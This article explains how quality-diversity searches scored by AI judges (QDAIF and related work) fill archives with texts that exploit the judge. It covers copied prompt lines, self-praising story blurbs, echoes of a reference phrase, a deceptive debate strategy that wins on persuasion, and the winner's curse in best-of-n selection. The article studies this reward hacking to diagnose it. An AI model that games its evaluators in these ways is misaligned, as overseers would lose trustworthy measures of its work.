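# How answers exploit the AI judge in quality-diversity archives

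## How AI feedback fills an archive of answers

Quality-diversity algorithms search for many good solutions of different kinds, rather than a single best one. The user names the traits in which solutions should differ, the program divides the range of those traits into compartments, and the search tries to find the best solution for each. Early applications had goals that a simulator could measure, such as a robot's speed, but no simulator can measure the merit of an essay. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the simulator with language models. In this method, called QDAIF, a model writes the texts, and a model also scores them and sorts them by kind.

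The search returns a grid of texts, each the highest-scoring of its kind. A text can get such a score because of some feature that the scoring model happens to rate highly, and Bradley and colleagues already suspected this of some of their texts. Such a text is hard to detect when the question is contested, because nobody can look up the right answer.

### Why look for several answers

Some questions, such as Dhingra's example of the capital of France in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), have one right answer, and any other answer is a mistake. When a question has several defensible answers, Dhingra judges a set of answers by how well it covers them. For example, a teacher preparing a debate on compulsory voting might want the best case for each position from firm opposition to firm support, which a single even-handed summary would not provide. Wu and Bodhwani draw the same distinction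 in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models should handle human disagreement. Tuning a model towards one broadly acceptable reply does not make it represent the range of views that people hold. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a varied set of answers can include views that nobody in the relevant population supports.

Asking a model the same thing repeatedly often produces similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where randomly paired texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Switching models added little variety. When 25 models each produced 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller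 group were versions of "time is a weaver". One way to get more varied answers is to use a search that directly rewards difference.

Scoring the answers is the harder problem. By contrast, *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) has an answer key. It fills a grid with database queries that solve the same task in different ways. Each query is first run and must return the same result as a reference query, so persuasive wording cannot get a wrong query accepted. Among correct queries in the same compartment, the shorter one is kept.

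A question about compulsory voting has no reference answer to check against, and a panel of readers does not supply one. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 independent human judgments on each item, and readers often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Model scores also tracked human ratings less well on answers where people's preferences diverged, as they do on contested questions.

### One iteration, step by step

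QDAIF builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). In their standard example, a user wants fast robots of every height and weight, and the algorithm returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of the two. The grid of combinations is called the archive, each compartment is a cell, and the highest-scoring solution in a cell is its elite. A solution's score is called its fitness, a term from evolutionary computation. Bradley and colleagues use "fitness" only for the model's score and "quality" only for human readers' ratings. The distinction matters because a text can rate high on one and low on the other.

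They tried the method on short opinions about eating vegetables, on stories about a spy and a politician, and on poems. For opinions and stories, one iteration runs as follows.

1. The program picks three texts from different parts of the archive.
2. It joins them into a prompt as examples. Each follows the same introductory line, such as "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the prompt ends where a fourth example would begin.
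3. A language model continues the pattern and so writes a new text that resembles the examples without copying them, at least usually. The technique comes from *Language Model Crossover* (2023), which compares it to the mixing of parents' traits in offspring.
4. The quality judge, a prompt that asks a language model whether the text is good, gives the new text its fitness.
5. The diversity judge, a prompt that asks the model about a trait such as sentiment, assigns the text to a cell.
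6. The program compares the newcomer with the occupant of that cell. If the cell is empty, or the newcomer has the higher fitness, the newcomer becomes the elite.

A new text can therefore enter any empty cell, but it enters an occupied one only if it scores higher than the current elite. Mouret and Clune note that some cells may never fill, either because no solution with those traits exists or because the search fails to find one. Each new elite can serve as an example in step 1, so its phrasing can spread to texts in other cells.

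The archive starts empty, so the first 50 iterations draw on either three hand-written texts (a seeded start) or whatever the model writes unaided (a zero-shot start). Of the hand-written texts, one is in favour of vegetables, one is against them, and one is neutral.

In these runs, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) wrote the text. A single model with 70 billion parameters served as both judges, using a different prompt for each. For poems, OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote one poem from the archive into another of a different genre and tone, then rated and labelled the result.

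### What the judges measure

The quality judge must answer "yes" or "no". The program ignores which word comes out and reads the probability that the model gives to each of the two:

fitness = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Dividing by the sum removes the probability the model gave to other words and gives a value between 0 and 1. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a May 2023 blog post on an early version of the method, describes the score the same way, as the normalized probability of an answer option. The formula also fits the examples that Bradley and colleagues print, where fitness values of 0.622, 0.731 and 0.881 recur. To three decimal places, it gives these values when the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 0.5, 1 and 2.

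A fitness of 0.99 thus means that the model is almost certain to answer "yes", not that the text is nearly perfect. A plain text that clearly meets the prompt's standard can outscore a brilliant one that meets it in an unusual way.

The diversity judge works in the same manner with two labels. For opinions:

position = P(positive) / (P(positive) + P(negative))

A position near 0 means a hostile opinion and one near 1 a favourable one. For stories, the labels are "horror" and "romance", or "tragedy" and "happy ending". The program then divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 cells of uneven width. The two middle cells are each 0.30 wide and the outermost ones only 0.005, because the model's probabilities cluster near the ends, and with equal cells the middle of the opinions archive stayed empty. As a result, texts at 0.992 and 0.996 count as different kinds of opinion, whether or not a reader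 could tell which is more favourable. A position near 0.5 may mean that a text is balanced or that neither label fits it. In one story run, a text containing only a web address was placed at 0.562 between tragedy and happy ending.

Poems are measured more coarsely, with GPT-4 rating each from 1 to 10 and picking the closest of five genres and of five tones. Its ratings of the same poem differed by at most one point between calls. Whole-number ratings often tie, so a new poem with the same rating as the elite replaces it half the time.

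The usual measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the elites' fitness over all cells, with an empty cell counting as zero. The main settings, and the highest QD score that each allows, were these:

| Texts | Traits | Iterations | Cells | Fitness scale | Highest QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | sentiment | 2,000 | 20 | 0 to 1 | 20 |
| Stories, one trait | genre or ending | 2,000 | 20 | 0 to 1 | 20 |
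| Stories, two traits | genre and ending | 5,000 | 100 | 0 to 1 | 100 |
| Poems | genre and tone | 200 | 25 | 1 to 10 | 250 |

On poems, QDAIF reached a QD score of 130, against 76 for 200 poems that GPT-4 wrote independently. The score combines the quality of the poems with the number of cells filled, so 130 could come from thirteen cells with perfect poems or from all 25 with middling ones. It is also a sum of the AI judges' ratings, so if they misrate a text, the QD score is wrong by the same amount, and the error can't be detected from the score alone.

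### A candidate enters the voting archive

The invented question about compulsory voting needs only five cells. Suppose that the quality judge answers whether a text is a clear and well-argued reply to the question, and that the diversity judge chooses between "for" and "against". Partway through the search the archive looks like this (all numbers are invented as well):

| Cell | Position | Fitness of the elite |
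|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 0 to 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Against | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Balanced | 0.20 to 0.80 | empty |
| For | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Strongly for | 0.95 to 1 | 0.88 |

The QD score is 3.41 out of a possible 5. The model writes a new answer: "A fine no bigger than a parking ticket would bring out the people whom parties now ignore, and anyone who dislikes every candidate could still hand in a blank ballot." The quality judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, so the answer's fitness is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The diversity judge gives "for" 0.66 and "against" 0.09, which puts the answer at 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88, in the "for" cell. The elite in that cell has a fitness of 0.84, so the new answer replaces it and the QD score rises by 0.06 to 3.47.

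If the diversity judge had placed the same text at 0.60, the text would have filled the empty "balanced" cell and raised the QD score by 0.90 to 4.31, without being any more balanced. A sorting error can add fifteen times as much to the score as a real improvement in a cell that already holds a decent text.

The archive also separates answers only by the differences its designer thought of. An answer based on turnout and one based on civic duty both belong under "for", so the archive keeps only one of them. Bradley and colleagues list the need to name the traits in advance as a limitation.

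### Why a top-scored answer can be poor

Suppose the search continues, and a reader finds that the elite in the "strongly for" cell is weak writing with a fitness of 0.97. There are three different explanations.

The judge may have scored the answer too high at random. In that case, nothing in the text explains the excess, and another call or a trivial rewording of the judge's prompt would have produced a lower score. GPT-4's one-point variation in scoring poems is a mild example. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes a worse one, in which QDAIF was tried on images and the model's feedback on quality and traits was too coarse and inconsistent to guide the search. Averaging several scores reduces this kind of error.

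The judge may also have a stable tendency to score some feature too high or too low. Repeating the judgment doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, meaning that their verdict on a pair of answers depended on the order of the answers.

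A judge's quirk can also be a failure to notice something. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on small edits, only some of which altered what the judge was supposed to measure. With the judges set to be about equally steady, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict under harmless edits, but only 0.319 for changing it when the edit mattered. They largely missed edits that made a claim more strongly committed. The judges weren't rating political stance, so the result may not apply to the voting archive, but strength of commitment is what separates "for" from "strongly for" there.

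The remaining possibility is that the judge answered correctly and the question was too narrow. QDAIF's own prompt for opinions is a clear case. Although it fills the role of quality judge, it asks only whether the text is closely related to the topic of someone saying whether they like vegetables, and why. A writer who says five times over that vegetables are boring is on topic, and "yes" is the right answer. (The prompt for stories asks for more, including good flow, an interesting plot and no repeated sentences.)

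Using a more capable judge does not necessarily fix a poorly framed question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) set out to count false assertions in a system of cooperating agents. But the judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that merely reported a teammate's mistake was counted as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the researchers scored them in the same way.

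All three causes can contribute to one elite's score, but a few checks help to tell them apart. Running the same judge again with small changes of wording exposes random error. Asking a different model the same question exposes a quirk, provided that the second model does not share it. To detect a question that is too narrow, a person has to answer the judge's exact question about the text and then say whether the text is any good. The question is at fault if the person answers yes to the first and no to the second.

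## What people found when they read the top-scored texts

Bradley and colleagues had people read and rate some of the texts from their archives, and printed each text beside its fitness and human rating. Many texts with a high fitness were good, but several of the highest-scoring ones were not opinions or stories in any useful sense.

### The reading study

The study covered 28 runs, which the paper calls experiments. Twelve used QDAIF or one of three variants, 12 used one of four simpler methods, and four scored texts by embedding similarity, a different technique described later. From each run, the researchers took five elites spread across the archive from one extreme to the other. Six annotators, all co-authors of the paper or selected colleagues, read the texts. Two of them rated each text independently, for a total of 280 annotations. They worked blind, seeing only the texts and the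 rating instructions.

Two people rated each text from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic. The annotators also labelled each text's kind, and on average agreed with the AI judge on 73% of labels. The two ratings of a text differed by 0.9 points on average. They were two points apart in 15% of cases and three points apart in 5%, so a half-point gap between two single texts is weak evidence that one is better. The human ratings below are averages of the two.

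Over most of the range, texts with a higher fitness also got higher ratings. Bradley and colleagues found that this relation broke down between 0.995 and 1. Averaging the ratings that they print for the 120 texts from the AI-judged runs and the simpler methods shows how sharply:

| Fitness | Number of texts | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 to 0.98 | 38 | 3.8 |
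| 0.98 to 0.995 | 45 | 3.8 |
| 0.995 and above | 18 | 2.3 |

Readers rated the top band lower than the bottom one. Between 0.9 and 0.995, where more than two-thirds of the texts lie, the two averages are the same, so the score was mostly useful for picking out the clear failures below 0.9.

Zero-shot runs account for some of the drop at the top. They produced ten of the 18 texts in the top band and many of the worst texts in the study. Without them, the top band still averages lower than the band below it (3.3 versus 4.1), but it contains only eight texts.

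All 18 texts with extreme scores came from searches that put high-scoring texts back into the prompt as examples. Three of the simpler methods never did this, and none of their 45 texts scored above 0.991, even though each was among the highest-scoring of its kind in a run of 2,000.

### Two verdicts on the same method

By the judge's QD score, QDAIF clearly beat all four simpler methods on opinions and stories. The researchers also computed a human QD score from annotators' ratings. Annotators had labeled each of a run's five texts as one of two opposites, such as positive or negative, or as neutral. The human score adds the average ratings for the three labels, counting an unused label as zero, and divides the sum by the maximum of 15.

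On this measure QDAIF got 0.772, and the best simple method got 0.767. That method uses a fixed prompt, which means that it shows the model the same three hand-written examples every time, whatever the scores. The near-tie hides opposite results on different tasks:

| Texts | Human QD score, fixed prompt | Human QD score, QDAIF | Average rating, fixed prompt | Average rating, QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
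| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Stories sorted by genre | 0.650 | 0.767 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Stories sorted by ending | 0.650 | 0.933 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.772 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

A difference of 0.005 is far too small to matter here, because the two annotators' QD scores for the same texts differed by more than 0.1 in five of the six sets used for the table.

The evidence is stronger for opinions, where both annotators gave full marks to all five texts from the fixed prompt, including one with a fitness of only 0.905. Those five texts' fitness values total 4.78, against 4.99 for QDAIF's five, so the judge gave the higher total to the set that readers rated almost two points lower. None of the three QDAIF variants matched the fixed prompt's result on opinions either; the best got 0.833.

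One possible reason is that the judge's prompt for opinions was too narrow. The prompt for stories was closer to what the annotators were rating, and readers rated QDAIF highest on stories. But the tasks also differ in other ways. With three good examples to imitate, the model already wrote opinions that readers thought were excellent, so the search was more likely to make them worse than better.

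Other outside measures also diverged from the QD score. When the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter writing model with a 70-billion-parameter one for stories sorted by genre, average ratings rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the final QD score was lower.

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" also tests its method, QDAIF, on writing programs to sort a list, where running the programs shows whether they work. With GPT-4 as judge, QDAIF got a QD score of 47 out of 90, against 43 for requesting a new program each time. QDAIF's programs passed the tests about as often (77 of 100, against 78 of the others), but they were in fact more varied. Bubble sort was the most common approach, and 53 of QDAIF's programs used something else, compared with 5 of the others.

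The poems had no such check, so QDAIF's lead there is GPT-4's verdict alone.

### Copied prompts and stories that praise themselves

Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, a term from machine learning for raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. In an archive, the feature that does this is a judge exploit. It raises a text's fitness, or moves the text to another cell, without the merit or difference that the judge is there to detect. These are some of the likely cases among the published texts:

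| Task | What the text contains | Fitness | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "eating vegetables makes you a good gardener, but eating meat makes you a hunter", then the prompt's introductory line, then both again | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| Opinion | "Vegetables are healthy for you, but I don't think they taste good", with the same copied line and repetition | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| Opinion | A preference for scrambled eggs over vegetables, stated three times in nearly the same words | 0.998 | 2.5 |
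| Story | "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." | 0.995 | 1.0 |
| Story | "The characters were believable, and the plot was very exciting." | 0.977 | 1.0 |
| Story | The title and author of a John le Carré novel, with a list of ingredients such as a spy and a politician | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Story | One sentence about the blackmail of a politician's son, printed twice | 0.998 | 2.0 |

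The first two opinions come from a zero-shot run in which all five sampled texts contain the prompt's introductory line or a close variant. The five texts have fitness between 0.993 and 0.999 and ratings between 1 and 2. The line probably appears in the texts because it precedes every example in the prompt, so a model can finish its opinion and then write the line again, as if starting the next one. Once such a text becomes an elite, later prompts can contain even more copies of the line to imitate.

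Seeding did not prevent repetition. In the seeded opinion run that Bradley and colleagues followed over time, early texts were short first-person opinions, and later texts repeated sentence openings more often. The seeded run's elite at the favourable end of the archive had a fitness of 0.999 and a rating of 2.5. It uses the phrase "vegetables and plant-based foods", which also appears in the judge's prompt, five times in three sentences about restaurants.

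Most of these opinions do say whether the writer likes vegetables, and why, so the judge's "yes" was correct. The annotators were answering a broader question, so their low ratings do not show that the judge misread the texts. But the judge was wrong about the gardener text, even on its own narrow question, because the text reports what "some people think" about gardeners and hunters, and nobody in it says whether they like vegetables.

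The high scores are harder to excuse for the stories, because their prompt asked for a high-quality story with a spy and a politician and listed repeated sentences and titles among the things to avoid. A sentence printed twice still scored 0.998, and a book title with a list of ingredients scored 0.996.

The self-praising texts come from a single zero-shot run, where four of the five sampled stories read like blurbs instead of stories. Both annotators gave all four the lowest rating. A blurb contains much of the vocabulary of the judge's prompt: a story, a plot, a spy, a politician and a claim of good quality. If the judge gave higher scores because of those words, deleting the praise should lower the fitness. The published scores are for complete texts only, so they don't test this.

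In the invented voting archive, the judge is asked whether a text is a clear and well-argued reply. The matching exploit would be an elite that reads, "This is a clear and well-argued case for compulsory voting, and it answers every objection." The text contains no arguments or replies to objections, but a reader who skimmed it might not notice at once.

Some texts with high fitness also got high ratings from people. In one story with a fitness of 0.995, a spy steals a document for a politician, whose son then recognises the spy and calls the police. Both annotators gave it 5. The judge also underrated a story about a man who hears footsteps outside his study at night, giving it only 0.777, while readers rated it 4.5.

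The study was small, with one run and five texts for each combination of method and task. The researchers chose the run with the median QD score and picked texts by their place in the archive, so they did not select the 18 texts in the top band for their high scores. The annotators worked blind, but they were insiders and may have recognised their own system's typical output. For individual cases, the captions mostly give likely reasons for a low rating, not reasons the annotators recorded.

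The judge was also a weak model by current standards. It scored 96% on a test of recognising sentiment but only 58% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, where guessing would score about a third. A current model might well reject a blurb presented as a story. So although the study is good evidence that a search can fill cells with bad texts that score near 1, we can't infer much from it about how often this happens with other models.

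### When fitness is closeness to a phrase

The four remaining runs in the study show a simpler exploit. They scored opinions with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Bradley and colleagues compared every opinion with a reference phrase, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods":

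fitness = max(0, cos(vector of the opinion, vector of the phrase))

The problem is visible in the formula, since hardly any text is closer to the phrase than a copy of it. A real opinion includes things the phrase lacks, such as a reason or a complaint about broccoli, and these can turn its vector away from the phrase's.

The search did find copies, including "You are an opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", which had the highest fitness of the 20 texts sampled from these runs (0.937) and a human rating of 1. At the top of the scale, higher fitness went with worse texts, and both annotators gave the lowest rating to all seven that scored above 0.9. The other 13 had an average rating of 2.3. The best-liked text, "Eating more vegetables and plant-based foods is fantastic", had a rating of 4 but a fitness of only 0.738.

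Each of the four runs had a counterpart that was the same except that it used the AI judge instead of embeddings. Readers preferred the AI judge's elites in all four pairs, and the overall average ratings were 3.2 against 1.9. Asking a language model a question therefore worked better than measuring similarity, even when the question was as narrow as the one about vegetables.

The same exploit had appeared in an earlier version of the method. Aleph Alpha's blog post of May 2023 describes a search for reviews of the film *Die Hard*. The search scored each review by its similarity to "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, the elite in one of the most favourable cells was "This is review for the movie Die Hard." The post calls this a type of reward hacking.

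The post also reports results for a larger archive of 400 cells, sorted by sentiment and by whether the review focuses on the characters. QDAIF reached a QD score of 136 on this archive, against 42 for the baseline. The post includes no ratings from readers, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from reviews and how much from echoes of the phrase.

### The fooling images of 2015

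A text that repeats its own label has a well-known counterpart in pictures. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) used MAP-Elites to evolve images. The judge was an image classifier, a neural network that gives a confidence score for each of many classes an image might belong to. The archive had a place for each class and kept the image with the highest confidence score for that class.

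Many of the elites made no sense to human viewers. Nguyen and colleagues report images that people cannot recognise but that a network labels as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. A few features typical of a class, such as a set of vertical bars, could be enough to produce the label. The self-praising stories seem to be a written version of the same problem, since they have several features of a good story but do not tell a story.

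The fault lay partly in how the images were selected, not only in how they were drawn. One of the two drawing methods produces regular, patterned pictures. People had used it on the website PicBreeder to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues note that classifiers can recognise images made this way. In their own experiment, images were selected using the classifier's scores instead of people's choices.

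The researchers tried to correct the judge by adding the fooling images to its training data as a new class and retraining it. *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015), an article on the data-science site KDnuggets, reports mixed results. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, confidence in newly evolved images fell significantly. But the search still found many new unrecognisable images that a network retrained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classified with 99.99% confidence.

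*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that images evolved on one network can also fool a second network with the same design and training but a different random starting point.

The comparison with QDAIF is limited. Each fooling image is a plain error, because anyone can see that a pattern of stripes is not a school bus. But readers may disagree about how weak an opinion on a contested question is, as the annotators of the vegetable opinions often did.

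### Outside checks on later archives

Few archives from 2025 and 2026 come with a published test of their elites against human readers or anything else outside the search. One exception is DebateQD, which evolves debating strategies and checks them against an answer key (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*).

In DebateQD, two copies of a language model read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge model, which has not seen the story, reads the debate and picks an answer. The search evolves the short instructions that tell a debater how to argue, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You lie". Seven families of instructions, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception, evolve separately for 20 generations. Fitness is an Elo rating, as in chess, so a win against a stronger opponent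 counts for more. An instruction gains fitness when its debater convinces the judge, whether or not the debater's answer is right.

The questions come from a reading test with known answers, so Reedi and colleagues could check whether persuasive strategies also helped the judge find the truth. They had each strategy debate a copy of itself and counted how often the judge picked the correct answer. In one set of runs, Elo and accuracy on unseen questions had a correlation of 0.892, where 1 would be a perfect match. In most conditions, strategies selected for persuasion did at least as well on unseen questions as strategies selected for helping the judge answer correctly. This is the best published evidence that selecting for a judge's preference can produce something of value. Debate may help here because, unlike in QDAIF, an opponent can point out a weak argument.

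The 0.892 correlation shows less about the top of the ranking, though. It covers all seven families, including one in which the search deliberately keeps the worst strategies as a control, so it may partly reflect the gap between inept strategies and the rest. It also comes from a run with only ten questions. QDAIF's fitness likewise tracked human ratings over the whole range but not among the highest scores.

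In an example run on 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the search, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deceptive strategies. They had limited each argument to 150 words to block a known exploit, since judge models tend to favour longer arguments.

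A debate about compulsory voting would have no answer key, so its texts can't be checked this way. The nearest recent evidence on such texts comes from studies of judges used outside archives. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of stories written by people and by language models. Human readers found the two groups largely indistinguishable on 11 aspects of creativity, with small exceptions in favour of the machine-written stories. The judge model strongly preferred the machine-written stories, although it was not told which ones they were. It gave all of them perfect scores on originality, value and several other aspects.

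A judge that gives every candidate full marks would be of little use in an archive, because its scores cannot separate a good story from a dull one. Each cell would keep whichever candidate arrived first or won a tie-break. QDAIF scores with probabilities, which avoids exact ties in most cases, but the difference between 0.995 and 0.998 may have nothing to do with what readers value.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds a similar weakness in model ratings of stories. The ratings agree well with people's on which story-writing system is better overall, but the correlation is only moderate to weak for individual stories. An archive depends on the scores of individual stories because each replacement compares only two stories.

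## Why keeping the best-scored answer selects for the judge's errors

A judge whose scores are right on average can still fill an archive with overrated answers. Suppose it scores half of all answers a little too high and half a little too low. The answers it overrates are more likely to win their cells, so the elites' scores are too high on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect the winner's curse, an economists' term for auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the lot is worth.

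### A model of one cell

Write the fitness of each answer as a sum:

fitness = quality + error

Quality is the score a perfect judge would give, and error is whatever this judge adds to or subtracts from it. If n candidates land in a cell during a run, the cell keeps the one with the highest fitness.

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σq and σe, then fitness is also normal, with standard deviation s = √(σq² + σe²).

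1. The expected fitness of the highest of n candidates is s × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. On average, error makes up a share σe²/s² of any fitness above zero, and quality makes up the rest. If the two vary equally, for example, each accounts for half. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this division by variances.

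Multiplying the two gives:

expected error of the elite = (σe² / s) × m(n)

expected quality of the elite = (σq² / s) × m(n)

If candidates landed evenly, each cell would get 100 in QDAIF's opinion runs and 8 in its poem runs. The expected maximum m(n) is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and 1.42 for 8. With a quality deviation of 1, the model predicts:

| Candidates | Error deviation | Elite's fitness | Elite's quality | Elite's error |
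|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A perfect judge would find an answer of quality 2.51 among 100 candidates. A judge whose errors vary half as much as quality would find one of quality 2.24, a small loss. When errors vary as much as quality, half of the elite's lead in score over an average answer is error. These errors don't cancel across the archive, because every cell selects for overestimates, and the QD score adds them up.

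### When more candidates make the elite worse

In this model, expected quality rises slowly as the search gets longer, and never falls. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 only raises m(n) from 2.51 to 3.24. So the winner's curse explains why elites are overrated, but not why readers rated the highest-scoring texts below those in the next-highest score band.

Gao and colleagues ran into the same puzzle in 2022 with best-of-n sampling, which draws n independent answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is what happens in a single cell if elites never go back into the prompt. Their judges were reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans, and smaller ones trained on its verdicts served as judges.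 As n grew, the answers' scores from the large model first rose and then fell. The curve fitted a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual output. It is 1.1 for n = 8 and 1.9 for n = 100. The constants α and β depend on the judge, and the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. They pointed out that independent normal errors cannot produce the fall in true score, so at least one assumption of the simple model must be wrong.

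The candidates may have no quality left to gain. The fixed prompt already produced opinions about vegetables that both annotators gave full marks. If all the candidates for a cell are about equally good, the one with the highest fitness is the one the judge overrates most, so quality stops rising but doesn't fall.

Another possibility is that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the expected quality of answers above a score threshold changes as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, expected quality keeps rising for as long as better answers exist. If errors have much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality falls back to that of an answer picked at random, because almost every answer with an enormous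 score is then an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. They also note that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice. According to Kwa and colleagues, a bounded reward can prevent the collapse when a model is trained on it. QDAIF's fitness is also bounded, since it cannot exceed 1, but the bound doesn't affect which answer a cell keeps. A cell keeps whichever of two answers scores higher, and squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged.

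Quality can also fall because the exploit itself makes an answer worse. A story that spends its few sentences praising its own plot has no room for a plot. For an invented example, take the judge with an error deviation of 0.5, and suppose that one candidate in 50 contains a phrase that the judge overrates so much that it beats every ordinary answer. Suppose also that answers with the phrase have a quality of −2. The elite's expected quality is then:

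| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Elite's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 87% | −1.44 |

Selection works as intended with 8 candidates because the phrase usually doesn't appear in any of them. Among 100 candidates, it nearly always appears and wins, even though the judge and the share of bad candidates are the same.

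The exploit doesn't have to win every time. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with a right answer, where right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Small samples then favour right answers, and very large samples favour wrong ones. For normally distributed scores, the highest wrong answer catches up with the highest right one at roughly:

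n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means are 1 apart, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 90 when they differ by a third. So a modest change in the judge can move the turning point from the size of a poem cell to the size of an opinion cell.

Yano and colleagues checked the pattern with six reward models on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers per pair. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The theory covers only problems with checkable answers, and the paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work. To apply it to answers about compulsory voting, people would have to replace "right" and "wrong" with something like "argued" and "padded", and judge which answers are which.

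Later experiments have also found this rise and fall. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, drew up to 1,024 answers per question on three sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of the highest-scored answer typically rose and then fell, while the judge's score kept climbing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists three other possible patterns: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a rise.

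The peak is higher when the judge has learned more about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and recorded the highest true score reached at any n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the sharply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

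All these judges were trained reward models. QDAIF instead asks a general language model a yes-or-no question, so its curve may have different numbers even if the shape is the same. To draw such a curve for an archive, people would have to rate elites saved at several points during a run. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, people rated only elites from the end of a run.

### Scores between 0.995 and 1

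The less the competing answers differ in quality, the more of the difference in their scores comes from the judge's errors. Early in a search, the candidates for a cell might include a bare web address and a complete story, which even a crude judge can rank. Later, a newcomer has to beat an elite that the judge already gives a confident "yes", so the only serious contenders are texts that clearly meet the judge's standard. If the standard deviation of quality among the contenders shrinks from 1 to 0.2 while that of the judge's error stays at 0.5, the error's share of the variance in scores rises from 20% to 86%.

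QDAIF's fitness formula also makes it hard to see how little it takes to reverse a ranking, because near 1 a large change in the odds of "yes" against "no" barely moves the score. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a borderline text from 0.50 to 0.60, but raises a text at 0.997 only to 0.998. That is still enough to replace an elite, and swapping in a synonym might do it without improving the argument.

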